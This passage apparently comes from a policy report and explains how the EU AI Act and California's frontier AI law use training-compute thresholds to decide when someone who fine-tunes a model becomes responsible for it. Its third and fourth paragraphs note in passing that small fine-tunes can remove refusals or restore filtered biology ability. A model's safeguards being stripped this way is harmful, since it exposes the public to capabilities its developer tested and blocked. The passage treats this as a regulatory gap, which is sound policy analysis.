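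### When the law holds a modifier responsible

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who fine-tunes another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. The Commission presents this threshold as a guide rather than a strict test.

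Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took. In that case, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of a fixed amount. For models that may pose systemic risk, that amount is 10²⁵ operations, and Toh and Jain note that the Act presumes such a risk above this level. A modifier of one of these models would therefore need to use about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to become a provider. For other general-purpose models, the fixed amount is 10²³ operations.

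This rule would cover Cursor's Composer 2. If the company's figures are right, Cursor used about three times the compute used to train the original Kimi model, which is nine times the limit. The rule would exclude nearly every other derivative discussed so far. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempt to restore filtered biology used 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining, so it would have needed about 600 times as many to reach the one-third limit. Removing refusals with 51 examples takes a far smaller share.

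A company can apply a rule based on compute before training starts, and the rule spares thousands of small developers from paperwork. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because a small amount of training can remove a safeguard or make an unreliable ability reliable. When fine-tuning uses less compute than the limit, the original developer remains the only provider, and the tests it ran before release may be the only ones anyone has run.

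California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, by contrast, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total, counting both the original training and the developer's own fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning of a model already above that threshold would therefore produce a frontier model, while a developer who starts well below it could greatly change a model's capabilities without reaching it.
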